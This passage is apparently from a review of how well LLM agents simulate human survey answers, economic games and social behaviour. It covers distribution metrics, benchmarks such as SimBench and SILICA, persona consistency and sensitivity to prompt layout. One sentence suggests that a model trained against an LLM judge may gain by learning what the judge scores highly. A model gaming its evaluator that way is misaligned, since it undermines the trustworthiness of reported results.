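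Low scores for wording are hard to interpret because neither study has an equivalent of the two-week retest, so it is unknown how closely users would reproduce their own replies if they saw the same post afresh. *ThreadBench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a whole set of simulated Reddit discussions with 9,817 real ones instead of matching individuals. It uses 12 measures of features such as tone and how similar the comments are to one another.

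### How to compare two populations

Suppose people and agents answer the same question on a five-point scale:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Agents | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |

The people are divided and most of the agents are in the middle, but both groups have a mean of 3, so a researcher who compares only the averages will find a perfect match. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, shows the difference. It is 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 for the people and 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 for the agents.

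Variance measures only the spread. To compare the full distributions, researchers often use total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match:

TVD = ½ × (|30 − 0| + |10 − 10| + |20 − 80| + |10 − 10| + |30 − 0|)% = 60%, or 0.6

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, takes into account how far the answers have to move, which total variation ignores. Here 30% of the agents' answers must move two steps from 3 to 1, and another 30% must move two steps from 3 to 5. The distance is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 steps, or 0.3 after dividing by the scale's width of 4. If the people had instead answered 0, 40, 20, 40 and 0 per cent, the total variation distance would still be 0.6, but the Wasserstein distance would halve to 0.6 steps. Wasserstein distance therefore suits ordered scales, while total variation also works for options with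 no order, such as political parties.

### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, used total variation to score 45 models on 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and ratings of jokes. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases about broad populations, and the other has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The score is

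S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform))

where "uniform" means an equal share for every option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an equal split scores 0. In the example above, an equal split of 20% per answer is only 0.2 away from the people, while the agents are 0.6 away, so the agents score −200. They would have done much better by spreading their answers blindly. In practice Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people really do split equally.

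The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which means its error was roughly 59% of the error from predicting an equal split. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on choices between actions. On questions about conspiracy beliefs or Machiavellian attitudes, even the best models often did worse than an equal split. Scores also fell when models had to predict the answers of a specific group, by an average of 1.24 points for groups defined by gender and 9.91 for those defined by religious practice.

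Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. They sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when answers split equally. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 tuning made predictions worse. The divided people in the example have an entropy of 0.93, so tuning tends to worsen predictions on questions like theirs.

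Hu's team attribute this to the goals of training. A raw model learns to give some probability to everything that people write, while tuning rewards a single best answer. Their statistical breakdown attributes a gain of 6.46 points to tuning, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points to narrower answers.

In SimBench, a tuned model states percentages for the whole group, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B, instead of answering as each member in turn, the way a simulated population does. Hu and colleagues chose this method because it worked better than reading the model's own probabilities for each answer. But a model could correctly report that a population is divided and still produce agents that nearly all give the same answer.

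*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gave two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the national result for a survey question and had them predict how particular groups answered. The total variation distance between predicted and real answers was about 0.06 on opinion surveys and 0.033 to 0.037 on another set of questions. These figures are not comparable with SimBench scores, because the models started from the national answer. On the opinion surveys, a simple statistical model that adds each group's usual difference from the national figure was nearly as close, at 0.068.

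Newer models appear to simulate participants less accurately than older ones. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested simulated populations on 15 social science studies. Three frontier models distorted response distributions and experimental effects more than a smaller model did, and in one study all of their simulated participants in the same condition gave identical answers. Chiron, a model trained on other human studies, had a distribution error of 0.0755, compared with 0.1248 to 0.1638 for the comparison models. Park and colleagues saw a similar change between model generations. With demographic prompts, answers from Claude Opus 5.5 agents had a standard deviation 70% of the human figure, while the older GPT-4o had shown little narrowing.

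### The "average persona"

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that the narrow range of agents' answers is the main limit on simulated societies. They say LLM agents tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical responses and leaving out unusual ones. One of their examples is a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses of 33, 50 and 66, but rarely chose the numbers between them.

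The missing answers can change what a group does. Suppose that only those who answer 5 in the example would start a protest. Then 30% of the real people would start one, and their neighbours might join in. None of the agents would start one, so the simulated town would have no protest, even though its average opinion exactly matches that of the real people.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, chosen from leading conferences and highly cited work. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings, and all 14 checked the mean. According to the review's table, the mean matched in seven studies, matched partly in five and was off in two. Only nine studies checked the variance, and seven of those found less variance than among real people. The other two are weak counterexamples, and the reviewers note that one of them never compared its variance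 directly with real data.

Checking both mean and variance matters most when the outcome depends on differences between agents, as with polarisation or tipping points. Nine of the 21 studies examined such outcomes, but only four of those nine checked both. The sample is small and hand-picked, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

Wu and colleagues consider low variance a basic property of current models because it appeared with many kinds of persona, model and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). They attribute it to training models to predict text, which favours common expressions. SimBench points to a different cause, since raw models, trained only to predict text, did better than tuned ones on the most divided questions.

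The low variance of simulated answers seems to depend partly on what the model is told about each person. When Park and colleagues replaced demographic prompts with interviews and survey answers, the standard deviation rose from 70% to 87% of the human figure, and the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.31 to 0.16 answer steps. The added information removed about half of the mismatch in that study, but it required interviewing every person to be simulated.

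### When the average is enough

Some research questions don't require simulated people to vary as real people do. Wu and colleagues suggest checking whether the question would still make sense if every agent were replaced by the population average. It may if the study is about which way average opinion moves or whether a market can reach a stable price, but not if it is about inequality, small minorities or tipping points.

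This is a reasonable defence of simpler simulations, but it assumes the average is right. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They calculate that surveying about ten people would estimate the human average about as accurately. Adding more twins would barely help, because random variation between twins accounts for little of the error.

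Low variance can also distort a finding about averages, because researchers usually report the effect of an experiment in standard deviations. If a treatment raises the average answer in the example by half a point among both people and agents, and leaves the spread unchanged, the effect is 0.31 standard deviations for people and 1.12 for agents, or 3.6 times as large. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, effects were too large by a median factor of 8.2 for demographic agents and 4.9 for agents with interviews and surveys. Park and colleagues warn that researchers who plan a study from such results will recruit too few participants. In the half-point example, researchers would recruit about a thirteenth of the number they need.

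## Do interacting agents reproduce what groups of people do?

Agents that match people when answering alone may still diverge from them when interacting with each other. To test this, researchers need experiments in which real people also interacted.

Bin Tareaf built SILICA, a benchmark based on such experiments, and ran it in August 2026 on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and all ran on a single consumer graphics card. The results cover 9,115 runs with language models and 150 with older rule-based agents.

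### Five environments with human anchors

SILICA's environments include the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the naming game and a set of single-round bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to split 100 points, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split. In the trust game, one agent sends points to another, who decides how much to send back.

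The fifth environment is the 11–20 game. Two agents each request a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. An agent gets a bonus of 20 points if its number is exactly one below the other's. Requesting 20 guarantees 20 points, but 19 earns the bonus against an opponent who requests 20, 18 earns it against one who requests 19, and so on. The choice therefore suggests how many steps ahead a player thinks. People most often choose 17.

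Bin Tareaf took the human comparison values from published experiments, mostly through meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Contributions and offers below are shares of the points available.

| Measure | Human anchor | Allowed gap | Models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods contribution, round 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, round 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 of 11 |
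| Ultimatum offer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.20 to 0.50 | must lie in the range | 0 of 12 |
| Naming convention | always forms | must form in most runs | 10 of 12 |
| Minority needed to overturn a convention | 21% to 25% | must lie in the range | 0 of 7 |

### How an equivalence test works

Researchers sometimes report that agents match people because a test found no significant difference between them. Noisier data make that result more likely. Suppose agents contribute an average of 0.57 of their endowment across five runs of a public goods simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and people contribute an average of 0.50. The 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.12 to 0.26. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with a gap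 of a quarter of the endowment.

An equivalence test assumes that two results differ unless the data show that they match. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest gap that would still count as a match. One test must then rule out a gap below the negative margin, and a second must rule out a gap above the positive one. If each uses the 5% level, both pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. Bin Tareaf set the margins before the first run.

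Qwen2.5-14B, for example, contributes 0.57 on average in round 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over 30 runs. The anchor is 0.50 and the margin 0.10. For 30 runs the interval extends 1.70 standard errors either way:

(0.57 − 0.50) ± 1.70 × 0.02 / √30 = 0.07 ± 0.006

The gap therefore lies between 0.064 and 0.076, and the model passes. An ordinary test would find a highly significant difference, because the interval excludes zero, but the difference is small enough to accept. In round 10 the model contributes 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.09, against an anchor of 0.15:

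(0.79 − 0.15) ± 1.70 × 0.09 / √30 = 0.64 ± 0.028

The whole interval lies far outside the margin, so the model fails.

The round-1 results depend heavily on the choice of margin. Going by the published means and standard deviations, a margin of 0.05 would cut the number of passing models from eight to about four. Qwen2.5-7B passes at 0.40, the edge of what the test allows. No reasonable margin would turn the round-10 failures into passes.

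### Agents match the first round and miss the rest

In human groups, contributions to the common pool usually decline as the game goes on. Many people will give as long as others do, and they cut back when others give less. Of the eleven models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, and three contributed the same amount. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, from 0.15 to zero.

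Agents make their first contributions before they interact, so the eight matches are weak evidence of how agents influence one another. They may not even show that the agents choose as people do. Two of the eight models averaged 0.50 in round 1 with no variation between runs, which suggests that their agents gave half every time. A real group with the same average would include both generous people and free-riders.

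The models did no better in the prisoner's dilemma. Ten cooperated in 73% to 100% of rounds and the other two in 7% or fewer, all outside the human range. Simple rule-based agents did better in both games. In the public goods game, contributions fell from 0.48 to 0.07 among agents programmed to give roughly what others give. Agents that repeat choices that have been rewarded cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, but they failed to reproduce the decline in the public goods game.

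Adding the option to punish made the mismatch worse. In the human experiment used for comparison, punishment raised contributions. Bin Tareaf could make the comparison for nine models, and in four of them the option to punish significantly lowered final contributions, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished.

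Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand punishment but react to it in the opposite way to people. The results fit this conclusion, but a correlation across models can't establish it. The correlation could also arise because agents punish more after contributions have fallen. A researcher could separate the two explanations by assigning punishments at random and recording how much each punished agent contributes next.

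### Changes in the instructions

SILICA also changes the set-up one element at a time to test whether results hold. Design-level changes alter what agents are told or how the simulation works, for example by giving agents a selfish persona, describing defection as exploiting the other player, or shortening agents' memory. Representation-level changes present the same information differently, for instance by putting the persona in a table or listing the two actions in the opposite order.

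Design-level changes significantly shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and representation-level changes did so in 8 of 71. Many of the design-level shifts are reasonable. For example, a selfish persona ought to make an agent less cooperative. The eight representation-level shifts are harder to defend. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's by 40. Phi-3 formed a naming convention in 90% of runs when its persona was written as a sentence and in none when it was written as a table.

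Only 8 of the 71 comparisons showed a significant shift, but the other 63 results were not necessarily stable. Most changed versions had only ten runs per model, and the correction for multiple comparisons sets a stricter significance threshold for each one. A non-significant shift could still exceed SILICA's fidelity margins, and Bin Tareaf did not run equivalence tests on these comparisons.

Some design choices that sound neutral had very large effects. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Negative findings were just as sensitive to design. Llama-3.1 never formed a convention in the standard version but always did with a selfish persona.

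Replacing the model can affect behavior as much as changing the prompt. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and its successor Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. Larger models did not consistently behave more like people. In the 11–20 game, the Wasserstein distance from human choices, scaled from 0 to 1, fell from 0.637 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.062 for the largest, Qwen3-32B. But Qwen3-32B's contributions to the common pool began far below the human level and fell to zero.

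### Changes in the payoffs

To test whether agents work out what to do or repeat what they have read, SILICA includes versions of games with a new cover story, different numbers, or payoffs that make the well-known behaviour unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma with changed payoffs, cooperating is the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as people often do at the end of the ordinary game.

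The ultimatum game gives the clearest test. Normally, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, so accepting any offer leaves them better off. People still often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, a responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so one trying to maximize its points should reject any lower offer. Only offers between 30 and 40 points distinguish this strategy from people's usual behavior.

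In the original design, both players ran on the same model, and most models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, which showed the offer at which each model begins to accept.

Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for reasoning, set the correct threshold for accepting offers in the altered game. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted those of 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds in the right direction but to the wrong value, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three did not move them. Another three had no threshold. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

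The twelfth model, Qwen3-32B, had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points respectively. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human threshold. That seems plausible, although a poorly calculated threshold could produce the same responses. Average rejection rates alone would not show any of these differences.

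### What one reasoning-trained model can show

R1-Distill's result suggests that training a model to reason helps it respond to a game's payoffs instead of to a familiar story. If so, some of SILICA's failures may be limited to an older type of model. But R1-Distill also differs from the other models in ways unrelated to reasoning, so its one success cannot show that reasoning was the cause. Comparing the Qwen3 models with their optional deliberation mode on and off would have been a cleaner test, but Bin Tareaf kept it off throughout. R1-Distill also completed only part of the benchmark, including 11 standard runs of the prisoner's dilemma instead of 30.

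The result also doesn't show that reasoning makes agents more like people. SILICA has no human data for the altered ultimatum game, and people guaranteed 40 points might well reject an offer of 42 as unfair. On measures that do have human data, R1-Distill matched people poorly. It cooperated in 73% of rounds and offered 20 of 100 points in the ultimatum game, half the human average. Park and colleagues, who built agents from interviews, found that their agents were already closer than people to the choice that earns the most. More reasoning could widen that gap.

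An accurate threshold is a good result for a researcher who wants to test AI agents themselves, because an agent that bargains for somebody should know when an offer is worse than no deal.

### Agreement without negotiation

In the naming game, six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which SILICA can count one. In the five models with full records, agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models had retrieved a convention from memory without negotiating.

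The design could explain this result more simply, because every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and the code substituted the first name whenever it could not read an answer. Bin Tareaf reran the game with a separately shuffled list for each agent. The five models now needed 75 to 129 interactions, so they did negotiate somewhat, but they still settled on the same name as before. This means they share a preference for the name itself.

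Seven of the eight models in this test reached a convention in every run. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, reached one in two runs out of three and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. Even so, it was faster than a classic rule-based version of the game, in which agents need a median of 2,076 interactions. The human anchor is only that a convention always forms, so agents can match it through a shared liking for one letter. (Researchers also dispute whether agents in the original naming-game study negotiated or recalled a known experiment.)

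In the version with a committed minority, two models tipped when the minority made up 20% of the population, five needed 30% or more, and two did not tip even at 40%. All seven tipping points lie outside the human range of 21% to 25%, but with 24 agents that range is only about one agent wide, and the two models that tipped at 20% barely missed it.

### Grading the claims

Bin Tareaf grades findings on a ladder with three tiers:

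| Tier | What a finding must do |
|---|---|
| 1, exploratory | Appear in the standard version for at least one model |
| 2, robust | Also keep its direction in at least 80% of versions, in at least three model families, and not reverse under the altered payoffs |
| 3, transferable | Also pass the equivalence test, with transcripts that fit the mechanism known from people |

No finding reached the top tier. Convention formation reached the second, and everything else stayed in the first, including the matches in round 1 of the public goods game. The first tier is very easy to reach, since a result in one model out of twelve is enough. Convention formation only just qualified for the second tier, because it held in exactly three families, the minimum, and two of those are successive generations of Qwen.

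Bin Tareaf publicly deposited an analysis plan about three hours before the first run. It included the equivalence margins and main outcomes but not the ladder, which makes the fidelity results more trustworthy than the grades. Bin Tareaf worked alone, and no independent analyst checked the work, although the data, code and transcripts are public.

The benchmark also included no frontier systems, so it provides no direct evidence about them. Its human anchors come mostly from Western participants, many of them university students. Bargaining behaviour varies between cultures, so an agent that misses an anchor might still resemble people from another culture.

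### Rule-based models as the yardstick

A simulation can also be compared with an older simulation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, took ten classic rule-based models, including Schelling's model of segregation and models of traffic, rumours and flocking birds. They replaced the hand-written rule with a language model that received the same observations and chose from the same kinds of action. For each classic model, they scored how closely a run reproduced the rule-based results:

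consistency = 1 − √(average of the squared relative errors)

Suppose the rule-based version typically ends with 80% like neighbours after 10 steps, and a run with a language model ends with 72% after 12 steps. The relative errors are 10% and 20%. The score is then 1 − √((0.01 + 0.04) / 2), or about 0.84.

Rule-based runs vary by chance, so even they don't score a perfect 1. Zhang and colleagues scored individual rule-based runs against the average of ten and got a mean of 0.911, which they treat as the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885. The ceiling isn't strict, because all three language models equalled or beat the rule-based runs on opinion dynamics. The models failed most clearly on a prisoner's dilemma tournament between fixed strategies, where the rule-based result barely varies and even small deviations lower the score.

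These scores look much better than SILICA's, but they measure how well a language model can stand in for a rule. Nobody checked the ten classic models against people in this test, and a perfect copy of a rule that describes people poorly will describe them just as poorly. In one of the study's variations, agents in the Schelling model also considered moving costs and had some patience. They settled into the same segregated pattern, but after 18 steps instead of 12. Real households do weigh such costs, so the slower run may be more realistic, even though a comparison with the rule counts it as a deviation.

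Zhang and colleagues also report cases with real data. In one, the researchers simulated 1,000 Twitter users, 300 with a language model and 700 with a rule, and compared the group's changing attitudes with those of real users during three social movements. For each movement, the best mixed population tracked the real changes more closely than the best purely rule-based one, with correlations of 0.72 against 0.48 for MeToo, 0.76 against 0.73 for the abortion debate and 0.61 against 0.45 for Black Lives Matter.

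At the individual level, the same study's simulated users took the same stance as their real counterparts in 90% to 97% of cases, but their F1 scores, which fall when a model misses rare stances, were only 0.34 to 0.37. A model that gave nearly everyone the most common stance would miss most dissenters and still produce this combination of high accuracy and low F1 scores.

In another case, simulated households moved around a map of Chicago. The researchers started each run from the city's segregation pattern in the 2010 census, but with 15% of households moved at random. During the runs, the Black–White dissimilarity index, which is 0 for an even mix and 1 for complete separation, rose from 0.716 to 0.782. The census value is 0.835, so the agents restored a little over half of the lost segregation. Hand-written limits on moves kept them from sorting too far, so the language model was not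 solely responsible for where they stopped.

A simulation can also match real data closely because the same data was used to adjust it. In a simulation of the German car market, the brands' simulated shares of sales were within half a percentage point of the real ones on average, but the researchers had used the real registrations to adjust the simulated shares. They rightly describe the result as a reconstruction, not a forecast.

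### Whole populations as the yardstick

The largest simulators have too many agents to compare with a laboratory group, so researchers compare totals, such as the number of trips in a city or the reach of a post, with real records. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents with jobs, homes, friends and money, and studied five social questions with groups of different sizes.

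The hurricane study has the strongest comparison with human behaviour. A thousand agents in a simulated Columbia, South Carolina, received weather updates as Hurricane Dorian (2019) approached. The share who travelled fell from 70–90% before the storm to about 30% during it, then recovered. Daily trips in real mobility data fell and recovered at similar times. The simulated and real curves differed most at the storm's peak, when an emergency planner would most need them to agree. Both curves are normalised, so they compare relative changes, not the number of trips.

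Piao and colleagues simulated a universal basic income by giving each agent $1,000 a month. Consumption rose and depression fell, as in a real trial in Texas, and they conclude that this validates the simulation's realism. The match is weak support, because a simulation that picked the direction of each effect at random would get both right one time in four, and a language model can easily guess that people given money will spend more and be less depressed. The comparison also doesn't test the size of the effects, which a policymaker would want to know.

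In the polarisation study, Piao and colleagues had agents discuss gun control but gave no human figures for comparison. When agents received only messages they agreed with, 52% became more extreme, compared with 39% in ordinary discussion. When they received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and 11% switched sides, so every agent moved towards its opponents. Piao and colleagues suggest that opposing content could reduce polarisation, but an effect with no exceptions looks more like language models being too agreeable than like people debating guns.

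In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated social networks with up to a million agents. They used agents running on the small model Llama-3-8B to spread 198 posts whose real paths through Twitter were known. For each post, they measured how many users took part, the length of the longest chain of reposts, and how many users took part at the widest point. The typical error was about 30%. The number of users and the width were roughly right on average, but the chains were too short.

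Averages over 198 posts can hide large errors, because a simulated post that reaches twice as many people as the real one can offset another that reaches far too few. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and also report errors minute by minute. Short chains matter if a researcher wants to know how to stop a rumour. Removing one post may be enough if the rumour spreads mainly from a celebrity to followers, but will achieve much less if people pass it from friend to friend.

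In the same study's Reddit experiment, agents herded more than people did only on comments that started with a dislike. Agents added more dislikes, while people tended to push the score back up. A test that used only initial likes would have shown a good match between agents and people.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues started agents with cautious views and had them discuss whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers and rated the agents' advice as more cautious over time. The experiment had no human group or human rater, so it shows how these agents drift but not whether people would do the same. Adding agents with the same bias does not bring the simulation closer to a real public, and it takes a lot of computing. The million-agent version took 18 hours per time step on 27 high-end processors.

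Zhang and colleagues point out that when nobody has tried a policy, there are no real outcomes to check a simulation of it against. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends using platform simulations to generate hypotheses and to run pre-tests for field experiments.

In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), a simulation pointed to a mechanism that supports cooperation in the public goods game, which SILICA's agents played badly, and experiments with people then confirmed it. Simulations can evidently suggest useful ideas even when agents' average contributions match people's poorly. But one success doesn't show how often such ideas fail. To estimate that, researchers would have to test a batch of simulated findings on people and publish the failures too.

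## Do agents stay in character, and do results survive small changes in design?

A simulation can match human data well even if its agents behave inconsistently over a run or its findings are not robust. A finding is not robust if it disappears when researchers change a detail that should make no difference, such as the layout of a prompt. Researchers have to test for both problems, because agents that always stay in character can still produce a result that depends on the layout.

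### Staying in character during a conversation

Simulated therapy patients often recover implausibly fast. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe models that play a depressed patient but become cheerful after a few exchanges, and simulated students whom a teacher can easily talk out of their preferred way of learning. They attribute these failures partly to training that rewards models for being helpful and harmless.

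To measure the problem, they had a larger model, Llama-70B, judge whether two texts were consistent (1) or not (0). They combined these judgements, *J*, into three scores. Below, *P* is the persona and *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>T</sub>* are the agent's *T* lines.

Agreement with the persona is the share of lines that fit it:

(1 / *T*) × Σ *J*(*P*, *r<sub>t</sub>*)

Agreement with earlier statements is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict nothing the agent has already said:

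(1 / (*T* − 1)) × Σ min *J*(*r<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>t</sub>*), with the minimum taken over all earlier lines *i*

Taking the minimum means one contradiction is enough to fail a line. The third score uses questions about the character, such as whether it enjoys crowds. After each turn, a model infers the answers from the conversation so far, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona.

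An agent can be consistent with its own earlier statements while contradicting its assigned persona. Suppose an agent playing a patient with social anxiety speaks ten times, avoiding crowds in the first five lines and praising crowded parties in the last five. Its agreement with the persona is 5/10, or 0.5, and its agreement with earlier statements is 4/9, or 0.44. If it praises parties from the start, agreement with the persona falls to 0 but agreement with earlier statements rises to 1.

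Abdulhai and colleagues found a milder version of this in conversations of 10 to 60 turns that they generated with three small models. As an ordinary chat partner, Llama-8B scored 0.99 for agreement with its earlier statements but only 0.62 for agreement with its persona. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the three models.

| Role | Agreement with persona | Agreement with earlier statements | Answers to questions |
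|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.51–0.82 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Therapy patient | 0.66–0.86 | 0.68–0.98 | 0.78–0.85 |
| Chat partner | 0.62–0.96 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.75–0.79 |

The judge agreed with human raters 77% to 80% of the time, depending on which of the study's averages is used, and the raters agreed with one another 69% to 73% of the time. But the judge and the raters agreed only half the time on the question-based score in ordinary conversation, so the 0.75–0.79 in the last row is weak evidence.

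Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-8B with reinforcement learning, using agreement with the persona as the reward. That score rose by 59% for chat partners, 38% for patients and 21% for students. An LLM judge supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what the judge scores highly. Human ratings supported the improvement, but they covered only ten conversations.

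*PICon* (2026), a method for interrogating persona agents over many turns, adds a retest score for whether an agent gives the same answer when asked a question again. An agent can avoid contradictions by dodging questions, so PICon's internal score is the harmonic mean of the agent's cooperativeness and its rate of non-contradiction. An agent with a cooperativeness of 0.2 and no contradictions gets 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. A further score measures whether claims about careers and employers match real-world facts, which would not work for an invented town such as Smallville.

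Researchers measure internal consistency less often in the simulations where drift could spread. According to Chen and colleagues, it is among the three most common kinds of task metric for simulated individuals, but not for simulated societies or studies of opinion dynamics.

### Staying in character over forty meetings

A 60-turn conversation is short compared with an agent's run in a simulated town. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) had pairs of characters meet 40 times, each time with a new scenario and a private goal for each character, such as persuading the other to donate to a charity. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1 played the characters. GPT-4 scored each character from 0 to 10 for believability and for reaching its goal, on two scales from an earlier benchmark, SOTOPIA.

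Goel and Zhu noticed that GPT-4 gave high believability scores to poor conversations, especially late in the series, so they added a checklist of eight failures. These include imitating the other character's personality, reciting a private goal and opening with topics from a previous meeting. Each failure lowers the score by 5 points, so a character that starts with 9 drops to 4 after one failure and to 0 after two.

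When agents received full transcripts of their earlier meetings, both scores fell over time for every model, and GPT-4o's fell most. Agents confused themselves with the other character and pursued goals from past scenarios. Human players, each paired with an LLM character, kept high scores throughout.

Goel and Zhu then replaced each transcript with a 200- to 300-word summary of what happened, which negotiating techniques worked and what the agent had learned about the other character. With the summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 scored almost perfectly to the end, and Llama-3.1 declined much less. Much of the apparent loss of character therefore came from how the researchers supplied the memories.

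Goel and Zhu wrote five harder scenarios that required knowledge from earlier meetings. Even with the summaries, the agents' goal scores dropped sharply in these scenarios, while the human players' scores did not. The agents remained believable, so an agent can evidently stay in character while making poor use of what it should remember.

The believability score measures consistency only roughly. Several checklist items concern conversational manners, such as leaving promptly once both characters have what they want, so a falling score may partly reflect rambling. The judge, GPT-4, also missed failures, as a human annotator failed 17 of 50 conversations that it had passed on the rule against reciting a private goal. The models date from 2024, so current ones may handle long transcripts better.

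### How consistent are people?

Perfect consistency would not be human-like. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their minds and that their consistency scores may penalise justified changes. It would be unrealistic for a simulated depressed patient to be cured in three exchanges or to never improve. A study of persuasion needs agents that can change their views.

The participants whom Park and colleagues interviewed repeated only 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. An agent that repeated all of them would be more stable than the person it represents. But an agent could match the 79.5% by changing about a fifth of its answers at random, so researchers would also need to compare which answers change and what prompts the change.

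In Goel and Zhu's human baseline, participants played assigned characters, so the results show that people can keep up a role over many meetings, not how much they change in their own lives. The human rate of change matters less when testing AI agents, because a customer-service agent that forgets its instructions is faulty even if human staff do the same.

### One persona in three layouts

Goel and Zhu changed the contents of an agent's memory. In a May 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues made a much smaller change, to the format of the agents' persona. They argue that claims from simulations should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind them. In their experiment, two agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Both had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. Ye and colleagues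 wrote this persona as prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

Cooperation differed between prose and bullets by 76 percentage points in gpt-5.2, about 77 in claude-haiku-4-5, about 36 in gemini-2.5-flash and about 1 in deepseek-v3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis published in October, reports slightly different figures. In gpt-5.2, cooperation was 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with bullets (95% confidence interval for the difference: 62 to 88 points).

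| Model | Bullets instead of prose | Table instead of prose |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

No layout is neutral for every model. Testing only prose and a table on gpt-5.2 would suggest that layout hardly matters, as would testing only deepseek-v3.2, where no layout has much effect. Bin Tareaf's benchmark SILICA found that changes in content shift results more often than changes in format, but these figures show that format effects can be large when they occur.

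The three personas differ slightly in meaning. The prose version mentions staying competitive in a subordinate clause, while the bullets and the table both contain the separate instruction "Stay strategic and competitive". This difference might explain the results for gemini-2.5-flash, whose cooperation fell by the same amount with the bullets and the table. It can't fully explain the results for gpt-5.2, which cooperated 97% of the time with the table and 23% with nearly the same words in bullets.

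Ye and colleagues also varied how they described the game and presented the record of past rounds. Calling the choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised gpt-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with the standard labels. Changing how the record was presented changed cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

Cooperation also appears unstable across the two experiments. In the labelling experiment, agents with the standard labels must have cooperated at most 80.7% of the time, since cooperation cannot exceed 100%. In the layout experiment, agents with the same prose persona and ordinary labels cooperated 98.2% of the time. Differences in the rest of the instructions probably explain the gap.

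### What happens when the agents interact

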